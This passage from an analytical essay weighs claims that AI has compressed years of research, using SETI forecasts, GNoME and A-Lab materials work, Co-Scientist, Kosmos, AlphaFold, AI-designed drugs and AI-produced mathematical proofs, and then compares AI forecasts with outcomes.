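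Such a design saves no time until someone builds it. Construction of LIGO began in 1994, and the observatory detected its first gravitational wave in 2015, after a major upgrade. Suppose a detector with 50 times the reach took ten years to build. A search that would take 100 years with existing detectors would then take 12, including construction, for a compression factor of about 8, but one that would take ten years would gain nothing. AI-designed telescopes could therefore help a survey like the 76-year pass through MeerKAT's list far more than a search that is nearly finished.

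Improving the control of an existing instrument avoids the wait to build a new one. *Improving Cosmological Reach of a Gravitational Wave Observatory Using Deep Loop Shaping* (Buchli, Tracey and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system that learned to keep LIGO's mirrors steady. The usual controls add noise as they correct the mirrors' movements. At LIGO's site in Louisiana, the new system cut this noise more than 30-fold between 10 and 30 hertz. The detector improves less overall because it has other sources of noise. In SETI, the nearest equivalent would be software that calibrates an existing array better or cancels more of its interference.

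### Automated laboratories

Automated laboratories provide the most direct measurements of how much AI can speed up physical experiments. In these labs, an AI chooses an experiment, robots carry it out, and the AI uses the result to choose the next one. To measure the benefit, researchers take the number of experiments a simpler strategy, often random choice, needs to reach a goal and divide it by the number the AI needs. This ratio is called the acceleration factor. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the published results and found a median factor of six.

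If each experiment took as long as before, six years of experiments would shrink to one. Robots that work faster or around the clock would save more time. But a skilled scientist usually chooses experiments better than chance, so the gain over a good human team is probably less than sixfold.

In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had used an automated laboratory to test more than 36,000 mixtures for making a protein outside living cells. GPT-5 cut the cost of production by 40% compared with the best earlier result. Nobody ran the same project without AI, so we don't know how much AI shortened the work.

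These laboratories gain much of their advantage by learning from every experiment. If one mixture yields more protein than another, the AI has a clue about what to try next, even when neither is good enough. Astronomers working on SETI rarely get such clues, because finding nothing at one star gives them almost no help in choosing the next.

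## The 2004 forecast that faster computers would find aliens by 2025

In July 2004 Seth Shostak, the senior astronomer at the SETI Institute in California, predicted that astronomers would detect another civilisation within about twenty years. He was counting on faster computers and new telescopes rather than AI. But he reasoned, much as many AI forecasters do, that if the speed of a search grows exponentially, work that seems likely to take centuries can be done in a couple of decades. His is one of the few SETI forecasts of this kind whose date has already passed.

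### From civilisations to a date

Shostak needed to know how many civilisations are transmitting and how quickly astronomers can check stars. For the number of civilisations, N, he used an equation that Frank Drake wrote in 1961:

N = R* × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × L.

Shostak (2009), in *When Will We Find the Extraterrestrials?*, explains the terms. R* is the rate at which stars form in the galaxy, fp is the fraction of stars with planets, and ne is the number of habitable planets in each of those systems. The next three terms are the fractions of those planets on which life begins, becomes intelligent and invents something like radio. L is the number of years a civilisation transmits. Nobody has measured the last four terms, so N is largely a guess. Drake guessed 10,000, and the astronomer Carl Sagan guessed a million or more. Shostak used that range, according to Space Daily's *First Contact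 Within 20 Years* (2004).

Each value of N implies a distance to the neighbours. Suppose the galaxy is a disc 100,000 light-years across and 1,000 thick, with a volume V, and that civilisations are spread evenly through it. The typical distance between them is then

d = (V/N)^(1/3),

which is about 920 light-years if N is 10,000 and 200 if N is a million. Shostak (2003), in *Alien life is not so far away*, puts the nearest civilisation between 200 and 1,000 light-years away, so he probably did a similar calculation.

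He based his estimate of the search's speed on Moore's law, the long-running trend for chips to hold ever more transistors. He also counted on the Allen Telescope Array and the Square Kilometre Array. He assumed computing power would double every 18 months until 2015, as it had for 40 years, and every 36 months after that. That gives 7.3 doublings from 2004 to 2015, a 160-fold increase, and another 3.3 from 2015 to 2025, a tenfold increase. Together, these increases would make the search about 1,600 times faster.

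If astronomers were checking 100 stars a year in 2004, at this growth rate they would be checking about 160,000 a year in 2025. By then they would have checked about 670,000 in total, 95% of them after 2015. The forecast could therefore have been on track for its first ten years even if the search had produced very little.

Exponential growth also means that the date depends little on N. If civilisations were a hundred times rarer, astronomers would have to check a hundred times as many stars, but that takes only 6.6 more doublings, or ten years at 18 months each. This is why, in Shostak's 2003 speech, guesses that differed at least a hundredfold gave dates only 13 years apart, from 2014 to 2027. *Intelligent life up there?* (Kanellos, 2004) reports that in 2004 he used Drake's estimate of 10,000 and arrived at 2025.

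Even if every assumption had held, a detection by 2025 would have been far from certain. According to Universe Today, Shostak expected searches to reach 500 light-years by then. If the galaxy had 10,000 civilisations, a sphere of that radius would contain 0.67 of them on average, so the chance of it containing at least one would be 1 − e^(−0.67), or about 49%.

The odds are worse when calculated from the number of stars. According to *SETI Observations of Exoplanets with the Allen Telescope Array* (2016), Drake put the chance of finding a transmitting civilisation at one in 10 million per star, equivalent to 10,000 civilisations among 100 billion stars. At that rate, a search of a million stars chosen at random would have about a 10% chance of success. Astronomers could improve those odds only by knowing which stars to leave out.

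### Objections

H. Paul Shuch ran the SETI League, whose members search mostly with small amateur telescopes. In *When Will We Achieve Contact?*, he thought it reasonable to predict how many channels and stars astronomers would cover, since both follow from past trends and planned investment. But he argued that nobody could predict even the century of contact, because the other end of the link is "completely out of our hands". He suspected that most civilisations communicate by means humans cannot yet imagine.

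Shuch also quoted Shostak's own statement that the calculation did not consider how powerful the transmitters are or how much of the time they are on, and that it assumed all N were detectable. Shuch thought a forecast had to account for these things. He also suggested that Shostak made the forecast because the SETI Institute was raising money for the Allen array and donors like to know when to expect a return.

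Shostak replied that he had used the SETI community's own assumptions. In *Feeling Lonely?* (Hartinger, 2004), he conceded that the estimates of N could be wrong. Bill Cochran, an astronomer who looks for planets, told Hartinger that searching for an advanced civilisation's radio waves might be like looking for smoke signals. *The SETI boondoggle*, a 2013 blog post, objected that signals weaken over the distances between stars, which cancels the advantage of having so many stars to search.

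Shuch was right about contact but too confident about technology. Two years later, in *When Will We Reach India?*, he admitted that one of his own forecasts had failed. In the 1990s he had predicted that 5,000 amateur SETI stations would be running by 2000, but there were just over a hundred.

### Later versions

Shostak first attached a bet to the forecast in 2003, when he promised everyone at a lecture in Bremen a cup of coffee if astronomers found nothing within two dozen years. Scientific American's *Intelligent Aliens May Know about Us Well before We Find Out* gives the deadline as 2027, which has not yet passed. When he repeated the bet to later audiences, he set later deadlines.

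| Year | Shostak's date for a detection |
|---|---|
| 2003 | Between 2014 and 2027 |
| 2004 | 2025 |
| 2009 | Between 2015 and 2027, with a bet on 2033 |
| 2010 | 2035 |
| 2012 | 2036 |
| 2016 | 2035 |
| 2021 | 2036 |

The later dates come from Shostak's own articles, Live Science's *Proof of Aliens Could Come Within 25 Years, Scientist Says*, and RNZ's *Scientists sense they are getting closer to discovering aliens* (2021). Shostak moved the date partly to leave a safety margin, adding ten years to 2027 for the bet, according to Big Think's *A Bold Prediction*. He also came to expect search speed to grow more slowly. In The Debrief's *SETI Astronomer Bets You a Cup of Coffee that We Find Aliens*, he says that the speed of SETI doubles roughly every two years, so a thousandfold gain takes 20 years instead of 15.

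His intermediate target is more informative because it does not depend on whether aliens exist. In 2009, he expected astronomers to have checked the nearest million star systems by 2027, then 18 years away. In Nautilus' *If ET Exists, We’ll Find Him in the Next 20 Years* (2016), he expected them to reach a million "within two decades", so the target was no closer after seven years.

### How each part turned out

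| Part of the forecast | Expected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | About 800 times the 2004 level by 2022 | About 600 times as many channels |
| Allen Telescope Array | 350 dishes | 42 dishes |
| Stars searched | A million by 2027 | About 360,000 observed at MeerKAT by mid-2026 |
| Detection | 2025 | None |

Computing came close to the forecast. Shostak recalls that the SETI Institute was monitoring 56 million channels around the time of the 1997 film *Contact*, and Sky & Telescope (2001) reported that the best receivers still covered tens of millions. MeerKAT's system, which began work in 2022, has about 540 million channels in each of 64 beams, or about 34 billion in total. This comparison somewhat overstates MeerKAT's advantage, because processing speed limits how much of the time it can record.

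The Allen array fell furthest short. Kanellos reported that it would start scanning in autumn 2004 with 32 dishes, and that expanding it to 350 would cost about $10 million. In spring 2009 Shostak was still waiting for its two SETI projects to begin. The array now has 42 dishes, 28 of them with new receivers, according to *A Large-Scale Technosignature Survey of the Anti-Solar Point*. With identical receivers, 42 dishes can detect a given transmitter about a third as far away as 350 could, so they cover about 4% as much space. SETI planners had also hoped for a radio telescope that could observe most of the sky at once by 2015, but no such search exists yet.

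The difference arose largely because companies all over the world bought faster chips, which made them cheap for SETI. Hardly anyone except SETI's donors had a reason to pay for the other 308 dishes.

The forecast for the number of stars is harder to judge. In 2010 Shostak expected the Allen array to be able to scan hundreds of thousands of stars by 2015. In late 2016 it was working through a list of 20,000, three at a time, although more computing power could have let it observe over 100 at a time. MeerKAT has since made up much of the shortfall. At its current rate of 29,000 new stars a month, it should pass a million in 2028, about a year later than Shostak's original target.

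But MeerKAT usually gives each star five minutes in a single frequency band. Shostak's 2009 count of fewer than 1,000 stars included only those that astronomers had examined carefully over a wide range of frequencies. By that standard, the total is still far below a million. Breakthrough Listen is still analysing the MeerKAT results, so many of these stars have been observed but not yet fully searched.

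Nobody has detected a signal. In October, BBC Sky at Night Magazine's *I’m very optimistic there's life out there* (2026) reported that there was still no sign of life beyond Earth.

### What finding nothing reveals

In 2009 Shostak wrote that if a generation of searching found nothing, there would be "something very fundamentally wrong with our assumptions". But *Quantifying the Fermi paradox via passive SETI* (2025) points out that silence is significant only if, given the assumed number of signals, astronomers would probably have noticed one by now.

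Suppose, as before, that one signal exists in the search volume with probability p. If astronomers search a fraction c of the volume with perfect recall and find nothing, Bayes' rule lowers that probability to

p(1 − c) / (1 − pc).

If p starts at 50%, searching a tenth of the volume and finding nothing lowers it only to 47%. Finding nothing in half the volume would lower it to 33%, and in nine-tenths to 9%. Real searches have covered far less than a tenth of the volume that Wright and colleagues defined, so their failure to find anything barely changes the estimate.

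Finding no signals can be stronger evidence against a claim that they are common. If Sagan was right about a million civilisations among 100 billion stars, one star in 100,000 has a transmitter, and MeerKAT's 360,000 stars should include 3.6 of them on average. If MeerKAT could detect every transmitter, the chance of finding none would be e^(−3.6), or about 3%. If it could detect only one in ten during a short observation, the chance would be 70%. So if MeerKAT found nothing, civilisations could be rare, or they could be common but have signals that are weak, intermittent or at other frequencies.

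Grimaldi and Marcy's *Bayesian approach to SETI* (2018) estimated how many signals as strong as Arecibo's radar might be reaching Earth from across the galaxy, starting from assumptions meant to favour no particular answer. If a search of the whole sky found nothing within about 1,000 light-years, the chance that over 100 such signals were arriving from farther away would still be more than 10%. To rule that out, astronomers would have to search to about 40,000 light-years, with telescopes thousands of times more sensitive than those of 2018. A single detection within 1,000 light-years, however, would make it almost certain that more than 100 signals were reaching Earth.

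The astronomers who surveyed planets with the Allen array did a similar calculation from their own null results. They estimated a one in 588 chance that an observation would find a transmitter, about 17,000 times Drake's guess. Their estimate was that high because they had made too few observations to lower it further, not because they had found evidence for so many civilisations.

Shostak would not take even a long silence as proof that humans are alone. In *When Does SETI Throw in the Towel?*, he writes that if astronomers have found nothing by the second half of this century, they should reconsider how they search. That is a sensible response to a null result, but it means that failing to find aliens by any given date would not refute the belief behind the forecast.

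### Forecasting effort and forecasting discovery

Recent forecasts about AI are mostly on the safer side of Shuch's distinction. MacAskill and Moorhouse predict how fast AI research effort will grow by extrapolating computing trends, the part of the forecast that Shostak got nearly right. To predict a discovery, a forecaster also has to assume that someone will pay for the instruments and that there is something to find.

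A forecaster can state that last assumption openly. Suppose Drake was right that one star in 10 million has a transmitter, and suppose every transmitter is always on and strong enough for MeerKAT to detect. MeerKAT would then have a 93% chance of finding at least one in a single pass through the 26.4 million listed stars it can observe. If AI and extra computing cut that pass from 76 years to 7.6, the likely discovery would come decades sooner.

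If there are no transmitters, the same speedup would only bring the null result sooner, but that result would still be worth having. Someone might initially consider two possibilities equally likely: that Drake's figure is right and every transmitter is detectable, or that there are no transmitters. The null result would lower their probability for the first possibility from 50% to about 7%, and it could arrive in the 2030s instead of around 2100.

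## Results said to have saved years of research

Companies and researchers have said that, in several cases, AI did years or even centuries of research in days. These claims are easier to examine than Shostak's forecast because the work is finished. But each claim depends on an estimate of how long people would have taken, and the estimate often covers only one stage of the research.

### GNoME and 800 years of crystals

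In November 2023, Google DeepMind announced that an AI system called GNoME had found 2.2 million new crystals. *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning* (Merchant and Cubuk, 2023) called this "equivalent to nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge".

GNoME generates possible crystals, some of them variations on known ones, and a neural network predicts how stable each would be. A crystal counts as stable if it would not break down into other compounds with less energy. Density functional theory, a slower physics calculation, then tests the predictions, and the results become new training data. Over several rounds, the share of predictions that passed this test rose from under 10% to over 80%. GNoME found 2.2 million crystals that were stable compared with previously known ones, but only 380,000 of them were still stable when also compared with one another.

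Merchant and Cubuk do not show how they calculated the figure of 800 years. They mention that computational projects had found 28,000 new materials in the previous decade, and at that rate 2.2 million would take 786 years. However, the 28,000 seem to be crystals that passed the stricter comparison. The matching figure for GNoME is 380,000, which would take about 136 years. Even this estimate assumes the older methods would never have become faster.

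Both figures are years of computer prediction and exclude the time needed to make the crystals. Other laboratories had already made 736 of the 380,000 crystals, fewer than one in 500. They worked independently of GNoME, so their results are evidence that some of its predictions were right, but GNoME did not save them any time.

Two experimental chemists, Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), doubted that the rest were much of a discovery. In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, they picked ten entries at random from the list of stable crystals and matched every one to a known structure. Ten is a small sample, but with all ten matching, we can be 95% confident that at least 74% of the list would too. They also counted about 41,700 entries, or 11% of the list, that contain strongly radioactive elements. One of these elements, actinium, is so scarce that a ton of uranium yields less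 than a milligram.

Their most serious objection is that GNoME often puts two very similar elements in separate, fixed positions, when in a real crystal they would probably mix at random. The physics calculation misses this because it effectively assumes a temperature of absolute zero, but chemists make most crystals in a furnace, where heat favours mixing. If the elements mix, the predicted crystal never forms, and the material that does form may be one chemists already know.

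In *Is Google's AI Actually Discovering 'Millions of New Materials?'*, Google DeepMind told 404 Media that it stood by all its claims and had deliberately put different elements into known structures. A later analysis, *Computed materials proposals depart from the structural memory of experimental discovery* (2026), gives this some support. In a sample of 5,000 GNoME crystals, 96% used a combination of elements missing from the main database of crystals reported since 1980, while 77% had a familiar ratio of atoms. The two sides therefore disagreed partly about what counts as new.

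That reply does not deal with mixing. The University of Bayreuth's *New Study Reveals Limitations of AI-Based Material Prediction* (2025) describes a program that predicts which crystals are prone to mixing. It flagged more than 80% of the materials in one database of computed materials. *Navigating Order-(Dis)Order Family Trees via Group-Subgroup Transitions* (2026) cites research suggesting that most of GNoME's structures have the same problem.

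### A-Lab's 17 days

Alongside GNoME, Google DeepMind publicised A-Lab, an automated laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Its robots mix and heat powders, then measure how the product scatters X-rays. Software identifies the product from the X-ray pattern and changes the recipe if the attempt failed. In 2023 the team reported making 41 new compounds in 17 days, out of 58 it had tried to make.

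The materials scientist Basita Das told Dairaghi that a chemist might produce one or two materials in five years (*Move over ChatGPT, here come AI-generated crystals*, 2026). At that rate, 41 materials would take one person between 100 and 200 years.

Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, examined the X-ray data and concluded that none of the compounds was new. About two-thirds were probably known materials in which the elements had mixed. In most other cases, the data fitted known compounds better, or chemists had already reported the material. They argue that showing a pattern fits the target is not enough, because a known material might fit the pattern just as well.

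In January 2026, A-Lab's team published a correction (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, *Author Correction*). They had checked the patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of the 40 reported successes, while the other four were inconclusive. They also explained that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) note in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* that the revised count of 36 out of 57 still includes compounds in which some of the elements had mixed.

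The two sides still disagree about what A-Lab made, but the correction removes the basis for saying that the lab saved a century of discovery. The robots' speed is not in dispute. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) accepts the campaign as evidence that a laboratory can run such syntheses automatically. At its rate of 57 targets in 17 days, one A-Lab would need about 310 years to try each of GNoME's 380,000 stable crystals, and a hundred would need about three. Working out what the robots had made was harder to speed up, and took more than two years of argument for a few dozen powders.

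### How many predicted crystals form

Di Gianluca and colleagues tried to make 34 compounds that large databases list as stable or nearly stable. These databases rely on the same kind of physics calculation as GNoME's, which is separate. The researchers melted the ingredients together with an electric arc and kept some samples at 1,000 °C for a week. They counted an attempt as a success only if the elements took their predicted positions and nobody had reported the compound before.

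Three compounds clearly met this standard. A fourth formed a new structure, but not the predicted one. Elements mixed in ten cases, and eleven samples separated into several compounds. Another method might have made some of the compounds that failed, so the 9% success rate may understate how accurate the predictions were.

Success rates vary widely between studies. Di Gianluca and colleagues describe one team that made 15 of 16 predicted compounds, all from a single well-understood chemical family, and another that made none of 15. Prein, O'Leary and colleagues (2025), in *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery*, used a program that estimates whether chemists could make a compound. They made 7 of 16 targets in three days, although six of the seven were already known.

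Under the cost-of-checking rule, once predictions take almost no effort to make, progress depends on how many attempts each success takes. A success rate of 3 in 34 means about 11 attempts per success, compared with just over one at 15 in 16. An AI that raised the success rate across chemistry to that of the best study would therefore speed up the laboratory work about tenfold, but another million predictions of the same quality would not speed it up.

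Chemists have made some use of GNoME. Slides by Google DeepMind's Aykol (2024) describe new chlorides that a team made with the help of GNoME's stability predictions. Naganuma and Kitagawa (2026), in *Experimental investigation of magnetic properties of MnFeCo4Si2 discovered by GNoME*, made a magnetic compound and found that its X-ray pattern fitted the predicted structure. But manganese, iron and cobalt atoms have 25, 26 and 27 electrons, so they scatter X-rays almost identically. Leeman and colleagues warn that X-rays may not show whether such atoms are ordered or mixed. Naganuma and Kitagawa do not report testing a mixed structure.

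The compound stays magnetic up to 1,039 kelvin, a useful fact that the prediction did not include. Leslie Schoop, one of GNoME's critics, told 404 Media that chemists know the properties of only a fraction of the 50,000 or so inorganic crystals they already have. For someone who wants a better battery, measuring those properties may take longer than finding more crystals.

### The AI co-scientist and a decade of microbiology

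In February 2025, the microbiologist José Penadés said that a Google system had taken two days to reach a conclusion that his team at Imperial College London had spent years reaching. The BBC's *AI cracks superbug problem in two days that took scientists years* described the team's work as a decade long.

The system, Co-Scientist, runs several copies of Google's Gemini model with different jobs. Some copies propose hypotheses, others criticise them, and others rank them in a tournament of simulated debates (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026, *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*). The system then revises the best hypotheses and repeats the process.

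Penadés's team studies pieces of DNA that spread between bacteria inside shells like those of viruses. A virus that infects bacteria uses its tail to attach to a host, and each kind of tail fits only a few species. The DNA makes its own shells but no tails, yet it is found in many species. The team had discovered that the shells can pick up tails from different viruses. Before the team published this, the AI system Co-Scientist ranked the same explanation first among its hypotheses.

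Comparing Co-Scientist's two days with the team's ten years is misleading, because the BBC reports that the ten years included several spent proving the result, and Co-Scientist did no experiments. If the team had spent seven years reaching the idea and three proving it, having the idea after two days would have cut the project from ten years to three, a compression factor of 3.3. If they had spent five years on each, the factor would be 2. The scientists said only that having the hypothesis at the start would have saved years, which is consistent with either split.

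The team also gave Co-Scientist a good deal of help. According to Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025), they provided their research question, an introduction and a list of references. New Scientist's *Can Google’s new research assistant AI give scientists ‘superpowers’?* reports that the material included the team's 2023 paper, which had already shown that the DNA takes tails from viruses. At that time, the researchers thought it could take them only from viruses infecting the same cell. They later discovered that the shells can also use tails floating outside cells, which explains how the DNA reaches so many species. Penadés told New Scientist that everything had been published, "but in different bits".

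This makes the result less original but still useful. Co-Scientist found something in existing research that the experts had overlooked. They had taken years to put the pieces together, perhaps because they believed in a limit that did not exist. Other AI systems they tried failed to find the answer, and some failed even when given the paper describing it. Penadés also said that Co-Scientist's other four suggestions made sense, and that his team had begun work on one they had never considered.

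One striking success is weak evidence of how often the system is right. Gottweis and colleagues measured its progress on 203 research goals mainly by its scores in its own tournaments. In a small test, experts ranked its answers to 11 problems against those of three other AI models, with 1 as the best rank. Its average rank of 2.36 was the best of the four, but random ranking would have given each an average of 2.5.

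Laboratory tests are better evidence. According to New Scientist, Co-Scientist chose three drugs for liver scarring and the Stanford researcher Gary Peltz chose two. Two of Co-Scientist's drugs showed promise on lab-grown liver tissue, but neither of Peltz's did. Another scientist objected that researchers already knew Co-Scientist's drugs could reduce scarring. Five drugs are also too few to show that the AI chooses better than an expert.

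In *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* (2025), Gottweis, Penades and colleagues say they tested the system on a question whose answer they already knew because an AI's hypothesis can take decades to validate. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) says the biggest question for policymakers and research funders is how to validate the coming wave of AI-generated ideas.

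### Kosmos and six months per run

Kosmos, an AI system from Edison Scientific, attempts a larger share of a research project than Co-Scientist does. Researchers give it a dataset and a goal, and it spends up to 12 hours analysing the data, searching the literature and forming hypotheses, then writes a report. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) say in *Kosmos* that an average run reads 1,500 papers and executes 42,000 lines of code. Scientists who worked with the company estimated that one full run did the equivalent of six months of their own research, which implies a speedup of about 365 times.

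People find it hard to estimate how long work they did not do would have taken them. The amount of activity is also a poor guide. At 15 minutes each, 1,500 papers would take over nine working weeks to read, but few scientists would read that many to answer one question. Three of the seven discoveries that Mitchener and colleagues highlight give firmer support for the claim of time saved. They matched results that people had already obtained without Kosmos, and that Kosmos had not seen during its run.

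Independent scientists judged 79.4% of the statements in its reports accurate. If the errors are independent, the chance that three such statements are all true is only about 50%, which matters for any conclusion that depends on all three. Accuracy was higher for statements about data or earlier papers, and fell to about 58% for those that combined evidence into an interpretation. A new discovery is usually an interpretation, so scientists would most need to check those statements. The six-month figure also excludes the time other people spent collecting the data.

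### AlphaFold and protein structures

The largest claim is about AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Biologists traditionally work out a protein's shape by experiment, for example by crystallizing it and scattering X-rays off the crystals, which can take years. In 2022 DeepMind and its partners released predictions for about 200 million proteins. Demis Hassabis has described this as a billion years of PhD students' time, assuming one student needs about five years per structure.

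That figure counts labour and doesn't directly measure calendar time. Laboratories had determined roughly 200,000 structures in 50 years. At that average rate, 200 million would take 50,000 years, but laboratories would never have attempted most of these proteins, many of which are closely related. A biologist may have saved a few years by having a particular structure, but only if their work required it.

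Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023) compared AlphaFold's predictions with experimental data and found that even parts predicted with very high confidence were sometimes wrong. They concluded that the predictions are valuable hypotheses that speed up experiments but do not replace them. For instance, a predicted shape can help researchers interpret X-ray data that they otherwise could not.

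The Innovation Growth Lab (2025), a research group that studies innovation policy, found that scientists who used AlphaFold submitted over 40% more new experimental structures. If AlphaFold caused the whole difference, the compression factor for this kind of work is about 1.4. This is a much smaller gain than a billion years of research saved, but it is based on what laboratories produced.

### AI-designed drugs

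Prediction can hardly shorten clinical trials, which are a long stage of drug development. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose a protein to target in a fatal lung disease and to design a drug, rentosertib, that blocks it. The company says it went from choosing the target to having a candidate for preclinical testing in about 18 months, instead of the usual several years. In 2025, Xu, Ren and colleagues published the results of a trial in 71 patients. After 12 weeks, lung capacity had risen by an average of 98 millilitres in patients on the highest dose and fallen by an average of 20 in those on a placebo. The results are encouraging, but each group had fewer than 20 patients, and the trial was mainly a test of safety.

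Suppose a drug normally takes four years to discover and eight to test. Cutting discovery to 18 months shortens the total from 12 years to 9.5, a compression factor of 1.26. AI could save more time by choosing drugs that are less likely to fail. Jayatunga, Ayers and colleagues (2024), in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, found that 80–90% of AI-discovered drugs had passed the first phase of human trials, well above the usual rate. In the second phase, which first tests whether a drug works, about 40% passed, close to the historical average. Few drugs had got that far, so the 40% figure could easily change.

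Zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug that chemists found with the help of computer simulation and machine learning, has gone further. In December 2025, its owner, Takeda, reported success in two large final-phase trials. Those trials still had to follow patients for months, however quickly the chemists had found the molecule.

### Mathematics

AI has shortened research most convincingly in mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. In November, a proof produced with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, which had been one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. On 2 December, Google DeepMind posted two papers in number theory, one of which proves a case of the Cohen–Lenstra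 conjecture, a set of predictions from the 1980s about class groups. Class groups measure how far a number system departs from the rule that every number factors into primes in only one way. Radar Digital (2026) reports that a team of AI agents did the work, guided by the mathematician Carlo Pagano, and that a computer checked the main theorems.

Proving a theorem is almost entirely thinking, with no observations, lab experiments or clinical trials to wait for, so Amdahl's law puts little limit on how much AI could speed it up. Computers can also quickly check proofs written in formal languages such as Lean. Once checked, a proof is a finished result, whereas a predicted crystal still has to be made.

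The Riemann hypothesis also shows how a proof can replace a search. The hypothesis is that all the numbers in a certain infinite set, the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function, lie on one line. Computers had checked about ten trillion of them without finding an exception. More checking could have refuted the hypothesis but never confirmed it, because infinitely many zeros would always remain. A proof covers them all. SETI has no such shortcut, because no theorem can establish whether a particular star has a transmitter.

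Nobody knows how long people would have taken without AI, but the age of a problem gives a rough idea. Suppose the moment when AI solved a problem was equally likely to fall anywhere in the time that the problem would otherwise have stayed open. If the problem was A years old, the probability that it would have stayed open for at least another t years is

A / (A + t).

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859, so A is 167. The rule gives a 90% chance that it would have stayed open for at least another 18 years, and a 50% chance of at least another 167. These numbers are only a starting point, because the rule doesn't account for what mathematicians knew about how close they were to a proof. Still, a saving of decades is plausible here, unlike in the case of A-Lab.

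The October manuscripts also show the limits of these time savings. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error. The Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, found in November that about 45% of the papers came with code that a computer could check, leaving nearly 400 without it. If a specialist needed 40 hours to referee each of those, they would take about 16,000 hours, or eight years of full-time work. Many specialists can share this work, so it need not delay the results for long, and AI may soon write the missing code.

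The model also made progress on only about 9% of the problems it received. This matters less to mathematics as a whole, which benefits from any solution, than to someone who needs one particular answer. Astronomers running a SETI programme need a particular answer, because success in another search would not tell them whether theirs had missed a signal.

### The claims compared

The savings for mathematics in this table are rough estimates based on the age of the problems. The other figures come from companies, researchers or journalists, except A-Lab's, which follows from Das's remark.

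| Result | Stated or implied saving | Basis of the estimate | Stage sped up | Stage that remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNoME | 800 years | Probably the past rate of computer predictions | Predicting stable crystals | Making them and finding uses |
| A-Lab | 100–200 years of one chemist's work | One or two materials per chemist in five years | Making and measuring samples | Identifying what had formed, and whether it was new |
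| Co-Scientist | A decade | Length of the team's whole project | Forming a hypothesis | Years of experiments |
| Kosmos | Six months per run | Collaborators' estimates | Analysing data and reading papers | Collecting data and checking conclusions |
| AlphaFold | A billion years of PhD work | Five years for each of 200 million structures | Predicting protein shapes | Confirming important details by experiment |
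| Rentosertib | A few years | Usual time needed to find a drug candidate | Choosing a target and designing a molecule | Larger and longer trials |
| OpenAI's manuscripts | Differs by problem | Age of each problem | Finding proofs | Refereeing papers without checkable code |
| Riemann hypothesis | Probably decades | Open for 167 years | Finding a proof | Understanding and using it |
| Cohen–Lenstra case | Possibly decades | Open for about 40 years | Finding a proof | Proving the other cases |

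## Whether research as a whole has sped up as forecast

Striking successes are poor evidence of whether research as a whole has sped up, because people pick them out after the fact. Forecasts are a better test, since the failed ones stay on record. Totals for an entire company or science, which include the projects that failed, are also better.

### Forecasts of AI progress

Most forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. In one from August 2025, he expected AI to solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems with known answers, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. His forecast was more optimistic than most, but AI had already reached 94% by September 2026.

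Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated AI the most. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July. AI researchers also underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast among over 1,000 of them was that AI would solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. AI solved one Millennium Prize problem in September 2026 and another, the Riemann hypothesis, in November.

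Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and Todd thinks they were only slightly so. He suggests that what they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) makes their record look much worse. By August, it had settled five forecasts, and only one had come true. The misses included Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code by 2025. The two reviews are compatible because the ledger collects the most prominent public predictions and grades them by their deadlines. A forecast that comes true a year late therefore counts as a miss there, though it would be fairly good by Todd's standard.

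Progress was also somewhat slower than the *AI 2027* scenario predicted. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress on the scenario's quantitative measures was about 65% as fast as predicted, and raised this estimate to about 75% in July.

All these reviews cover what AI can do and how much people use or pay for it. They don't measure the pace of science, which could stay the same even as AI gets much better at set problems. Todd notes that AI has not yet had large effects on GDP or employment, which is what he and most other forecasters expected.

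### Forecasts about science

A few forecasts do mention scientific results. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in June 2025 that 2026 would probably bring systems that can "figure out novel insights". That November, OpenAI predicted that AI would be able to make very small discoveries in 2026 and more significant ones from 2028. AI has already done all of this in mathematics, making the more significant discoveries two years earlier than predicted. There are fewer examples in the laboratory sciences, though Co-Scientist's hypothesis about bacterial DNA would probably count as a small discovery.

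Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 that it expected powerful AI, as Amodei defines it, in late 2026 or early 2027. In June 2026 Amodei still thought it would take another year or two of progress. If it arrives in 2027, the deadline for his biology forecast will fall between 2032 and 2037.

The US government's Genesis Mission, launched in November 2025, aims to use AI to double the productivity of American research within a decade. That requires growth of about 7% a year and is far less ambitious than Amodei's factor of ten.

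OpenAI set a goal of building an automated "research intern" by September 2026, meaning a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

| Forecast or goal | Due | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Altman: systems with novel insights | 2026 | Met in mathematics |
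| OpenAI: very small discoveries | 2026 | Met |
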